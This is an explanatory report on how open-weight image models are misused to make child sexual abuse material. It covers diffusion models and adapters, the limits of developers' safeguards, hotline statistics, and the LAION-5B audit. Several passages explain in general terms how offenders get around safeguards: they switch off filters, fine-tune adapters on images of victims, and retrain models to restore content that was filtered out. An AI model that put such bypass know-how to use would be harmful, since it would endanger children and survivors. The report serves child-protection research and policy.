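# Open-weight image models and the limits of developer-side child safety controls

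## How image models are released, adapted and misused

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let people use them through a website or app. Others publish the model as a file, which anyone can download, run on a private computer and alter. People use these published models for illustration, design, research and amusement, but some have also used them to make sexual imagery of children. Such imagery is usually called child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. The term "AI-generated CSAM" covers any CSAM that someone made or altered with a generative model, whether or not it shows an identifiable child.

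Developers, websites, police forces and legislatures have all tried to stop this misuse. How well they can succeed depends on how the models make images, what control a developer gives up by publishing a model, and who handles the model afterwards.

### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes two processes. In the first, a program takes a training picture and adds random noise to it, a little at a time, until no trace of the original remains. In the second, a neural network learns to run this backwards. It receives a noisy picture and its caption, and estimates the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind the Stable Diffusion models, express the goal as an error for training to make as small as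 possible. In simplified form it is

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program really added, x_t is the noisy picture at step t, y is the caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate. The small θ stands for the weights: the numbers inside the network that training adjusts until the estimates are good.

Suppose a user types "a corgi in an astronaut suit", an example from *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), an interactive guide for non-experts, describes how the software turns this prompt into a picture. The software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a text encoder turns these into lists of numbers that carry information about how the things described look. The network starts from random noise, predicts which part of it does not belong in a picture matching the prompt, removes some of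 that part, and repeats the process many times. Broad shapes appear before fine detail, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains. A final component expands the result into a full-sized picture.

Rombach and colleagues designed their network to work on a compressed version of the picture instead of on every pixel. They wanted to widen access, because training the strongest earlier models had often taken hundreds of days of processor time, which few laboratories could afford. Partly because of this compression, Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer with an ordinary graphics card.

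Its first version had just under a billion weights. Anyone with those numbers and a short program to run them has the model. The weights mostly hold general patterns, such as what fur looks like, how light falls on glass, and which shapes go with which words, rather than copies of the training pictures. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and MIT, cites a test in which researchers looked for copies of 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated training pictures and found only 109 near copies.

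An image model can draw combinations of properties that were missing from its training data. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small models on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, leaving out some of the eight combinations. The models learned to draw the missing combinations when asked, and the ability appeared rather suddenly because a combination is right only if every property is right. A model that gets each of the three properties right half the time gets all three right one time in eight, while a model that gets each right 90% of the time gets all three right 73% of the time.

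Larger models can also combine familiar concepts in new ways, but not dependably. Okawa and colleagues found that a version of Stable Diffusion could draw lizards in unusual colours, but when asked for an unusually coloured panda, it tended to change the background or lighting instead. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the variety of combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of pictures. Going beyond the range of the training data was even harder. Models trained on two to seven circles were right only about half the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine.

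The most relevant of these experiments for child safety used photographs of faces. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained models on pictures of people with blond hair and pictures of people in eyeglasses, with no picture showing both. The models could still produce blond people in eyeglasses. Kale and colleagues chose this pair as a proxy concept, a harmless stand-in for an illegal one. They worry that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography could combine the two even if its training data contained no CSAM. Blond hair and eyeglasses are easy to combine, and the panda example shows that combination can fail. But the result shows that removing CSAM from a dataset, though necessary, does not by itself determine what the finished model can depict.

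### Fine-tuning and adapters

An illustrator who wants a model to draw in her own ink style can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on scans of her drawings. If she then asks for a lighthouse, the model draws one in her line and shading. The general-purpose model she started from, called the base model, could already draw lighthouses, and fine-tuning added only her style.

Fine-tuning the whole model produces another file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computing power. It leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a limited set of changes in a small separate file called an adapter. The illustrator can give her adapter to a friend, who has to load it alongside his own copy of the base model because the adapter doesn't work without one.

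The same procedure can teach a model a person's face or a type of scene, and Mai and colleagues note that adapters can turn a general-purpose model into one that specialises in CSAM. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. Mai and colleagues also describe offenders combining components that are each harmless alone, so filters and laws that treat each file separately may miss the abusive capability.

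### What a developer loses by publishing the weights

Users can reach a hosted model, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, only through its operator's servers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the protections OpenAI reported: it filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked the generated images, required registration, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system. Researchers still got some sexual images past these protections, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people.

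Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months after OpenAI's DALL-E 2, with a licence and a filter for sexual images, but neither did much to prevent misuse. Most of OpenAI's protections ran on its own servers. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) observes that a downloaded model keeps no connection to protections of that kind.

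Once people have downloaded a model, its developer no longer sees what they do with it. The developer can ask for contact details before a download, but these record only who took a copy. It can also build a faint watermark into the model's pictures, but this helps only after a picture has surfaced, and Mai and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether watermarks survive fine-tuning. The licence may forbid abuse, but the developer has no user account to suspend if someone breaks it. The safety filter is separate software that the user can switch off.

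The developer also cannot take the model back once others have copies. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two of OpenAI's language models. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to the hosted GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped distributing the file.

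Only the safeguards a developer builds into the weights remain after a model is downloaded. The developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns certain things, try to erase a concept after training, or try to make the model resist harmful fine-tuning. Users can't simply switch these safeguards off, but enough further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can realistically hope only to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Such safeguards should therefore be judged by how much effort an abuser needs to get past them, which is harder to measure than whether the model refuses a prompt on the day of release.

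Operators that host image models can control how they are used, but some do not. Mai and colleagues cite an audit by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng of 155 services that swap one person's face onto another's body. When the auditors asked for nude results, 70% of the services complied.

### What open release is good for

The case for open weights is that they also let outside scientists examine and alter a model without asking its developer's permission. Much of the research on erasing concepts or resisting harmful fine-tuning depends on that access. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight language model whose release allowed independent safety research on a system close to the frontier.

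A model that runs on the user's own machine also sends no prompts or pictures to a company, which matters to a clinic working with patient scans or a designer with an unannounced product. A small studio can adapt an existing model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. When weights are open, no single firm sets the price or decides which lawful pictures people may make. Kamachee and colleagues hold some developers responsible for foreseeable harm, but they count research and the dispersal of power as real benefits. They say their findings do not show that open-weight models are harmful on balance, and they argue for better safeguards rather than prohibition.

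The benefits and harms of open-weight models are hardest to separate when it comes to privacy. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, point out that an offender who works entirely offline is harder to detect.

### Three kinds of imagery

AI-generated CSAM is made in different ways. Sometimes a person alters a photograph of a real child, for example with a face swap or inpainting, in which a model fills in a selected part of a picture. Inpainting has ordinary uses, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photo, but undressing services use it to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

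In other cases the whole picture is new but shows a real child's likeness, often because someone has fine-tuned a model on images of that child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues stress that the child may be a classmate or relative who had not previously been abused, or a survivor whose old abuse images still circulate.

Lastly, some pictures are wholly synthetic and show no identifiable real child. They may still involve victims, because the model may have been trained on photographs of actual abuse, and realistic synthetic images add to the material that police must search to find children in danger.

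In the United States, whether a synthetic picture is criminal can depend on whether it shows a real child or an invented one. According to Mai and colleagues, the Supreme Court's 2002 ruling in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* means that the constitutional protection of free speech covers wholly synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Congress responded in 2003 by prohibiting obscene synthetic depictions. In England and Wales, one statute covers photorealistic AI images and another covers drawings, cartoons and other non-realistic images, and neither requires that the child exist. It can also be unclear whether an image shows a real child, because a generated face may reproduce a real one only in part, and Mai and colleagues found no guidance on how close the resemblance must be.

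### The supply chain

Kamachee and colleagues trace the route an image model takes from developer to user. Adding the dataset at the start gives six points on that route, and different measures apply at each.

| Point in the chain | What happens there | What can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Someone gathers captioned pictures, usually from the web | Comparison with digital fingerprints (hashes) of known CSAM; removal of other chosen kinds of images |
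| Developer | A company or laboratory trains a base model and decides how to release it | Training-data filtering, concept erasure, tamper resistance, testing before release, release in stages |
| Hosting site | A website such as Hugging Face or Civitai stores and distributes models and adapters | Checks on uploads, blocklists of known harmful files, takedowns |
| Adapter maker | Someone fine-tunes a base model and passes on the result | Tamper resistance in the base model; laws against making or supplying abuse generators |
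| Consumer service | A business puts models behind a simple website or app | Lawsuits, removal duties, pressure from app stores and payment firms |
| User | Someone makes, keeps or shares images | Prosecution for the images |

People download models, change them and upload the new versions, so a file that one site removes can reappear on another. A user with some technical skill can also skip consumer services and get what they need directly from a hosting site. Even so, Kamachee and colleagues think intervention matters most at developers and hosting sites, because there are far fewer of them than users.

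Kamachee and colleagues argue that a careful developer can still prevent some misuse, even though poorly protected models are already in circulation, because small obstacles change what most people do. They cite research on piracy in which removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, and they add that many of those who make fake intimate images are themselves minors. This is a fair argument about casual offenders, such as a teenager with a classmate's photograph, but it is much weaker for a committed offender who already has a working model on his own computer. The piracy figures do not show how many offenders are of each kind.

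The law also limits who can test whether a safeguard works. Kale and colleagues describe the legal position from a mainly American perspective. Developers generally may not possess CSAM or train on it, and they may not generate it to test a model. Hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation may hold the images but may not test what a model can produce. Police may do both but often lack the money or expertise. Researchers therefore test most safeguards on proxy concepts. Mai and colleagues say that good results on a proxy might not carry over, because a model may represent the illegal content differently from the proxy and because offenders may adapt models in ways the experiment did not imitate.

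## What investigators have found and what the counts measure

Because the law lets few people handle this imagery, most public knowledge of it comes from hotlines. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, act on tips and search for the material themselves. In the United States, companies that learn of CSAM on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearinghouse that passes the reports to the police. Both organisations publish figures on AI that have risen steeply, but they count different things, and neither set shows how much of the imagery came from open-weight models.

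### Custom models of real children

In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models on one dark web forum. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), some reproduced the likenesses of identified victims of sexual abuse, and others those of child actors, influencers and young sports stars. Others were made to produce a kind of sexual image rather than to depict a particular child.

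The 202 models come from one forum at one time, so the number is a poor estimate of the total in circulation. The IWF thinks the total is probably much larger, because offenders also trade models in closed groups and over encrypted networks that its analysts can't see. The number of pictures can't be worked out from the number of models either, because one model can produce any number of pictures.

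The IWF describes one victim, whom it calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and the pictures he took spread widely. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained adapters on those pictures and offered the adapters to others for free.

The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate CSAM, based partly on what offenders write to each other. On some dark-web forums, members warn against hosted models because an operator could trace users, and some forums ban members who try to use one. This is good evidence about a community that prizes anonymity, but much weaker evidence about people who never visit such forums, such as a schoolboy who uses an undressing service on a classmate's photograph.

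### What the IWF counts

The IWF confirmed 193 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2024 and 491 in 2025. In 2025 it confirmed 311,610 reports of CSAM of every kind, according to the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026), so AI imagery appeared in about 0.16% of them, or one in 635. (Another IWF total for the year, 312,030, gives the same share.)

A report can contain many files, and the AI-generated share is larger if one counts files instead of reports. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images analysts recorded in 2025 were AI-generated (1%), as were 3,443 of the 63,682 criminal videos (about 5%).

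The videos changed most. Analysts found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is so large partly because the 2024 count was so small, but the change was real. The synthetic videos that analysts saw in 2024 flickered and jerked, and by the end of 2025 they were seeing realistic films with several characters and sound. The IWF notes that developers released several open video models during 2025 and that offenders began using them immediately. Of the IWF's figures, this one comes closest to linking a rise to the release of open models. The link rests on timing and on what analysts saw, because the IWF does not break the videos down by the model that made them.

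Images and videos together came to 8,029 in 2025, a rise of 14% according to the IWF. That implies a total of about 7,040 in 2024, of which all but 13 were still images. Videos rose to more than 3,000 in 2025, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. Offenders may have moved from pictures to videos, or analysts may have spent their time in different places.

The fall did not last. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, Pandey (2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The 4,512 excludes videos, while the IWF's earlier total of 8,029 combined 4,586 images and 3,443 videos. The 4,512 is also 74 lower than the earlier image count, a difference of less than 2% that may reflect a later revision.

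In early 2026, analysts found AI images at 2.8 times the monthly rate of 2025. However, 2025 was a low year, and the half-year total for 2026 is still slightly below the roughly 7,000 images implied for all of 2024.

The IWF also grades material by severity. In 2025 it placed 65% of AI-generated videos in Category A, the most serious class in British sentencing, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. It concludes that offenders are using AI to make more violent material. That may be true, but the higher share is not enough to establish it, because Category A covers all penetrative sexual activity as well as sadism. AI-generated still images were more likely than other criminal still images to be in Category A (23% against 15%), but also more likely to be in Category C, the least severe (64% against 50%).

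### What companies report to NCMEC

NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that companies filed more than 99% of them. In 2023, NCMEC began tracking reports connected with generative AI. It received 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*.

NCMEC counted 440,419 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, up from 6,835 in the same months of 2024, according to *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025). The New York Times gave a higher figure, 485,000, in a story about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Of those reports, 380,000 came from Amazon.

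In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traces the problem to the form that companies fill in, which has one box marked "Generative AI". A company may tick it because a user made a synthetic image, because a user typed a prompt asking for one, or because the company found an old photograph of abuse in data it was about to train a model on. These reports all look alike unless the company adds an explanation.

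The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (January 2026) reported that "the vast majority" of AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon's scans of its training data. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn took Amazon's reports to be matches with known images of real victims, and so concluded that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM.

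Amazon checked images and videos from the public web against hashes of known abuse images, and set its software to accept loose matches so as to miss as little as possible. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon says that it filed 1,098,047 reports about this material, but that 99.60% were false positives and only 4,376 were CSAM. It withdrew the other 1,093,671 after people reviewed the matches.

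The scan was still worth doing because, before training, Amazon removed everything it had flagged, including 4,376 items of confirmed abuse material that might otherwise have gone into its models. But NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash, so nobody at the clearinghouse could have spotted the errors. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable. Amazon has since supplied web addresses for the confirmed items.

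NCMEC's totals moved accordingly. In *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published that March, it gave 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025 and noted that 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained nothing the police could use. Its current figure is "more than 400,000". The drop is almost exactly the number of reports that Amazon withdrew, which is very probably the reason for it. NCMEC divides the remaining reports as follows:

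| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A connection with AI, but too little information to tell what AI did | more than 200,000 |
| A user putting an existing CSAM file into an AI tool or altering it there, with no text prompt | more than 145,000 |
| A user uploading a file and typing prompts to try to generate CSAM | more than 30,000 |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | more than 12,000 |
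| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as sexual chat | more than 3,000 |

Reports of training data therefore made up nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total NCMEC first published, but only about 3% of the corrected total. The corrected rise since 2024, from 67,000 to more than 400,000, comes overwhelmingly from other kinds of report. The 2024 figure may also be too high. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, and if its scans were already producing errors on the same scale, a large part of the 67,000 was false.

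### Where the 8,400% comes from

On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported that reports of AI-related child sexual abuse material had risen 8,400% in two years. The figure comes from Childlight, a child safety institute that released its *Into the Light Index 2026* that day. As Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) explains, Childlight took NCMEC's 4,700 reports for 2023 and its 400,000 or more for 2025. The calculation is

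(400,000 − 4,700) ÷ 4,700 ≈ 84.1

or an increase of about 8,410%. Childlight used the total without Amazon's withdrawn reports. With the 1.5 million that NCMEC had published in March, the rise would have come out at nearly 32,000%.

The percentage is arithmetically correct, but it describes reports, not pictures. Half of the 2025 reports do not show what AI had to do with the case, and only about 7,000 concern a user who had generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM. Childlight's researchers themselves warn that better detection and changes in reporting may explain part of the increase. In 2023, few companies had a routine for reporting misuse of an image generator, and NCMEC did not add a way to flag individual files as AI-generated until October of that year.

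### Why no count isolates open-weight models

If a man runs an open-weight model on his own computer and shows the images to nobody, neither the IWF nor NCMEC will hear of them. If he posts them on a dark-web forum, the IWF may find them, but only if its analysts are looking at that forum. If he uploads them to a social network, the company may detect them and report them to NCMEC, but the company may not notice that a model made them.

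Trying the same thing on a hosted model can trigger a report on the first attempt, before any picture exists. The 30,000 reports of users uploading files and typing prompts are of this kind. NCMEC's count is therefore weighted heavily towards hosted services, especially those that monitor their users and report what they find. In the first half of 2025, Amazon and OpenAI together filed about 94% of the AI-related reports. Because a company that monitors its users closely can add thousands of reports and an unmonitored open-weight model adds none, ranking AI products by these figures would risk punishing the careful companies.

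Companies also label few of the AI-generated files they report. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted the files had labeled just over 11,000. This suggests that a missing AI label is almost no evidence of how a file was made.

The IWF's analysts record a picture as AI-generated only when the place they found it, or data attached to the file, shows that it is. They used to recognise many synthetic pictures by their glossy look, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked. They can identify some only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. As the models improve, the IWF is likely to file more synthetic pictures as photographs. This error makes the IWF undercount AI-generated pictures by more each year, whereas new reporting habits push NCMEC's count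 up.

The IWF's results also depend on where its staff search and how long they spend there. One forum with a large archive could change a year's total. The IWF says its findings do not measure global prevalence.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask children directly. The IWF cites a study in 11 countries by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT, in which at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. That is far more than any hotline has recorded. But a child can report only the images she knows about, and she will rarely know which program made them. Good surveys are also scarce. Childlight found that only 22 of the 103 countries and territories it examined had representative surveys covering abuse both online and in person.

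Measuring the role of open-weight models would require a representative sample of images and evidence of how each was made, perhaps from computers that police seize. Hotline figures cannot provide this. They show that the material exists, that its quality has improved and that it copies real victims. They also show a very large increase in the number of videos that IWF analysts find. However, they provide no baseline for judging whether a particular safeguard or takedown reduced the number of images made with open-weight models.

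### Harm to children and to investigations

The clearest harm is to survivors, because new pictures of them extend a crime that had ended. A woman whom the IWF calls Megan, who was abused more than ten years earlier, feared that an altered image could make it look as if she had enjoyed the abuse. The IWF also cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which predates today's image models. Nearly 70% of the survivors who answered constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen their pictures, and 30% said this had already happened. Synthetic pictures of survivors add to the images from which they could be recognised.

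Children are also victims when a model copies their likeness, even if nobody has physically abused them. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Some offenders blackmail children who refuse to send a real picture by making a fake nude and threatening to publish it. The child can truthfully say that the picture is fake, but that does little to stop classmates or relatives from seeing it.

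Synthetic images also make it harder for police and hotlines to help real victims. A realistic picture of an unknown child may show someone who needs rescuing, so an investigator has to treat her as real until there is reason to think otherwise. Searching for a child who doesn't exist takes time away from finding real victims, but an investigator who wrongly dismisses a photograph as synthetic may leave a child with her abuser. The IWF adds that defendants may claim genuine evidence is fake, though it says such arguments are still limited.

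So far, this burden comes more from uncertainty than from volume. The 158,000 files that NCMEC has classed as AI-generated built up over three years, while companies sent it 61.8 million files in 2025 alone. A single doubtful picture can still take many hours to assess. Amazon's million mistaken reports, which came from a precaution against abuse, outnumbered all other AI-related reports in 2025.

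### Could synthetic images replace real ones?

The IWF says there is no evidence that AI-generated CSAM works as a method of harm reduction. It rejects the argument some people make that synthetic images could reduce demand for photographs of real abuse by giving people with a sexual interest in children pictures made without harming a child.

The substitution argument depends on images made without any material from real victims. Such images may be possible in principle, since a model can combine things it has learned separately. But much of what the IWF finds comes from models that offenders have trained on photographs of abuse and used to depict particular children. For someone like Olivia, these substitute images are themselves harmful.

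Investigators' findings also point against the assumption that people use synthetic pictures instead of real ones. IWF analysts often find the two kinds posted side by side. Among NCMEC reports where the role of AI is known, the largest group, with more than 145,000 reports, involved users who had put an existing CSAM file into an AI tool. These users were using AI to do more with abuse imagery they already had.

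However, a man who had given up photographs of abuse and looked only at synthetic images on his own computer would appear in neither organisation's figures. Hotlines learn about people who post, trade and upload material, and those people are the least likely to have made that switch. The records show that many offenders combine the two kinds of material, but they do not rule out that some people replace photographs with synthetic images.

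The IWF argues that viewing such material strengthens sexual interest in children and may lead to abuse in person. It relies partly on surveys of people who use CSAM by the charity Protect Children Finland. In one, 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought contact. In a later study of 1,546 people, 10% said they had sought contact with children online at least weekly after viewing CSAM or other illegal violent material.

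These answers are alarming, and they make it hard to describe such viewing as a safe outlet. However, they do not show how much the viewing contributed to contact-seeking. People who already intend to approach children may also be more likely to look for CSAM, and the surveys had no comparison group of similar people who did not view it. The questions were also about CSAM in general, not synthetic images. Researchers could not lawfully or ethically test for causation by giving such images to one group and withholding them from another.

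Whether synthetic images cause contact abuse remains uncertain. The claim that they prevent it is weaker, because nobody has measured such a benefit, and acting on the claim would mean tolerating material that already injures identifiable children.

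## Stable Diffusion and LAION-5B: cleaning a dataset after release

People who study offenders' forums can sometimes tell which model made an image, though hotlines seldom can. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-safety technology, has followed dark-web communities devoted to the sexual abuse of children. According to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders in these communities two years after its release. By then, companies and researchers had tried filtering the training data for the next version, cleaning the dataset behind both versions, and removing version 1.5 from Hugging Face.

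### The first versions

Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022. A research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich had developed it with the New York company Runway, and Stability AI had supplied the computing power. Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, describes two safeguards. The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use and had to accompany every copy. A classifier, on by default, checked finished pictures and removed unwanted ones, though the announcement said its settings "can be readily adjusted". Stability AI had also run a beta test, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that it included attempts to make intimate images of real people.

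Runway released version 1.5 that October. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request. The complaint was about ownership rather than child safety, but it helps to explain why Stability AI could later tell journalists who asked about version 1.5 that another company had released it.

Neither the licence nor the classifier was part of the weights, so what the model could generate depended mainly on its training data. Most of that data came from LAION-5B, a dataset compiled by the German non-profit LAION. LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of pictures, with captions and some technical details, rather than the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the pictures from the original websites. LAION took the addresses from Common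 Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used software to discard pictures that did not match their captions. It also scored each entry for how likely the picture was to be sexual.

LAION tried to keep CSAM out with an image classifier and a set of keywords. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who later audited the dataset, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that some of the keywords made little sense. "Underage", for example, is a legal concept that an image classifier has not learned. Thiel thought LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had asked a child-safety organisation for help while compiling the dataset. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, public chat messages show that LAION's leaders knew of the risk as early as 2021.

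The first Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad cross-section of LAION-5B, including entries that LAION's classifier had scored as probably sexual. Their training data therefore included both adult sexual images and ordinary photographs of children, the mixture that worries Kale and colleagues.

### Filtering sexual images out of version 2

Stability AI addressed this mixture a year before the audit. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* explains that the company trained it on a subset of LAION-5B after removing adult content with LAION's classifier. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model could not safely contain both children and sexual content. Developers had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW", he wrote, using the abbreviation for "not safe for work". (Removing the children instead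 gives only limited protection, according to CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*.)

Some users accused the company of censorship. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model on sexual content themselves. He also said that adding something to a model is much easier than removing it. That is a good reason to filter before training, but it also helps users of an open-weight model who want to put the missing content back.

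The filter also removed many harmless pictures. It "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks the company loosened the filter, trained the model further and released the result as version 2.1. It said the new filter still removed adult content while making fewer mistakes, but the announcement gives no error rates for either filter.

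OpenAI had made much the same choice for its hosted model DALL-E 2 earlier that year. It removed violent and sexual images before training because, as OpenAI explains, the model would otherwise learn to produce such images and might do so even when nobody asked for them. The filter removed about 5% of the data, including many harmless images. OpenAI tested the approach by training two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. According to The Decoder, filtering significantly reduced explicit content but also made the model more biased.

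Like Mostaque, OpenAI said it filtered heavily because adding data later is easier than removing what a model has learned. But any user of Stable Diffusion 2 could add data by training the model further, while only OpenAI could do this with its own model because it kept the weights.

This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two models' records. But OpenAI also ran other controls on its servers, so the comparison can't show how much DALL-E 2's data filter protected on its own. The GLIDE test isolates the filter better, but it measured explicit content in general, not sexual images of children, and no one in the test tried to fine-tune the filtered model.

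### How the audit worked

In the summer of 2023, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research institute that studied the misuse of technology, reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make CSAM. Researchers generally assumed that such models had learned about adult pornography and about children separately and were combining the two. That September, someone who had seen suspicious captions in LAION-5B contacted Thiel, then the observatory's chief technologist. This person had already raised the problem elsewhere, but no one had acted.

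In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined several automated checks with confirmation by people legally permitted to view the material, because he could not lawfully review the images himself.

The first sample, based on the tip, produced no matches. Thiel then tried entries with more suspicious captions or LAION scores. He sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's hotline, then examined the matches, removed errors and noted cases where it could not judge a person's age.

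Thiel used the confirmed cases to help choose hundreds of thousands of further entries to check. PhotoDNA can detect only pictures already in its databases, so he also used a Thorn classifier to look for abuse images that no hotline had recorded, and sent the most likely ones to the Canadian centre. Finally, NCMEC supplied a list of cryptographic hashes. These match only identical files, since any change to a file completely changes its hash, but computers can compare them very quickly across billions of entries.

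The audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM. Outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, about one for every 5.8 million entries in the dataset.

The true number was almost certainly higher than the 1,008 confirmed images. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were dead by late 2023, but they may well have worked when developers downloaded the pictures in 2022. If links to CSAM had died at the same rate as the rest, the original number would have been about 1,440. Thiel expected CSAM to disappear faster than other pictures, which would make it higher still. He also checked only the more suspicious entries, and abuse images that no hotline had seen were harder to find. His "gut feeling" was that the dataset had contained two to five times as much as he found.

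Stability AI responded that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and that its filters removed unsafe content before it reached the models (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*). This is a reasonable defence of version 2, because most of the CSAM that Thiel found was among entries with high scores for sexual content, so a filter for adult pornography would have removed most of it too. The defence does not apply to version 1.5, which Stability AI had helped to pay for but did not release. Stability AI was also right that Thiel examined the whole list, while each model learned from only part of it, so nobody can assume that all 1,008 images went into any particular model.

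It is also unclear how much those images changed what the models could do. Thiel's report, which 404 Media quotes, concludes that the CSAM probably had some influence but not necessarily a large one, because the model could already combine sexual activity and children. Measuring the effect directly would require training one model with the abuse images and another without them, which would be illegal. Thiel also considered it a problem that some abuse images appeared in the dataset several times, because the repetition reinforces images of particular victims.

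Thiel could do the audit only because LAION had published its list. OpenAI said it did not use LAION's data, but outsiders had no comparable list for DALL-E 2. Thiel suspected other models had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted their developers to open their training data to outside audits. Fortune (2023) notes that the Stanford team scanned no other public dataset for its report. Once the problem in LAION's data was found, open model weights made it much harder to repair.

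### What LAION removed

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. LAION (2023) called this a temporary measure while it made sure the data were safe. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist with only a day's notice, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION asked everyone with a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspect links.

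Cleaning the list was harder than Thiel had expected. If LAION had removed only the abuse links, anyone could have compared the new version with an old copy and obtained a directory of CSAM. LAION solved this by also deleting tens of millions of other entries. The abuse links make up about one in 29,000 of the deletions, so the comparison does not reveal which they are. People who hold the old dataset can still clean their copies by deleting everything that is missing from the new version.

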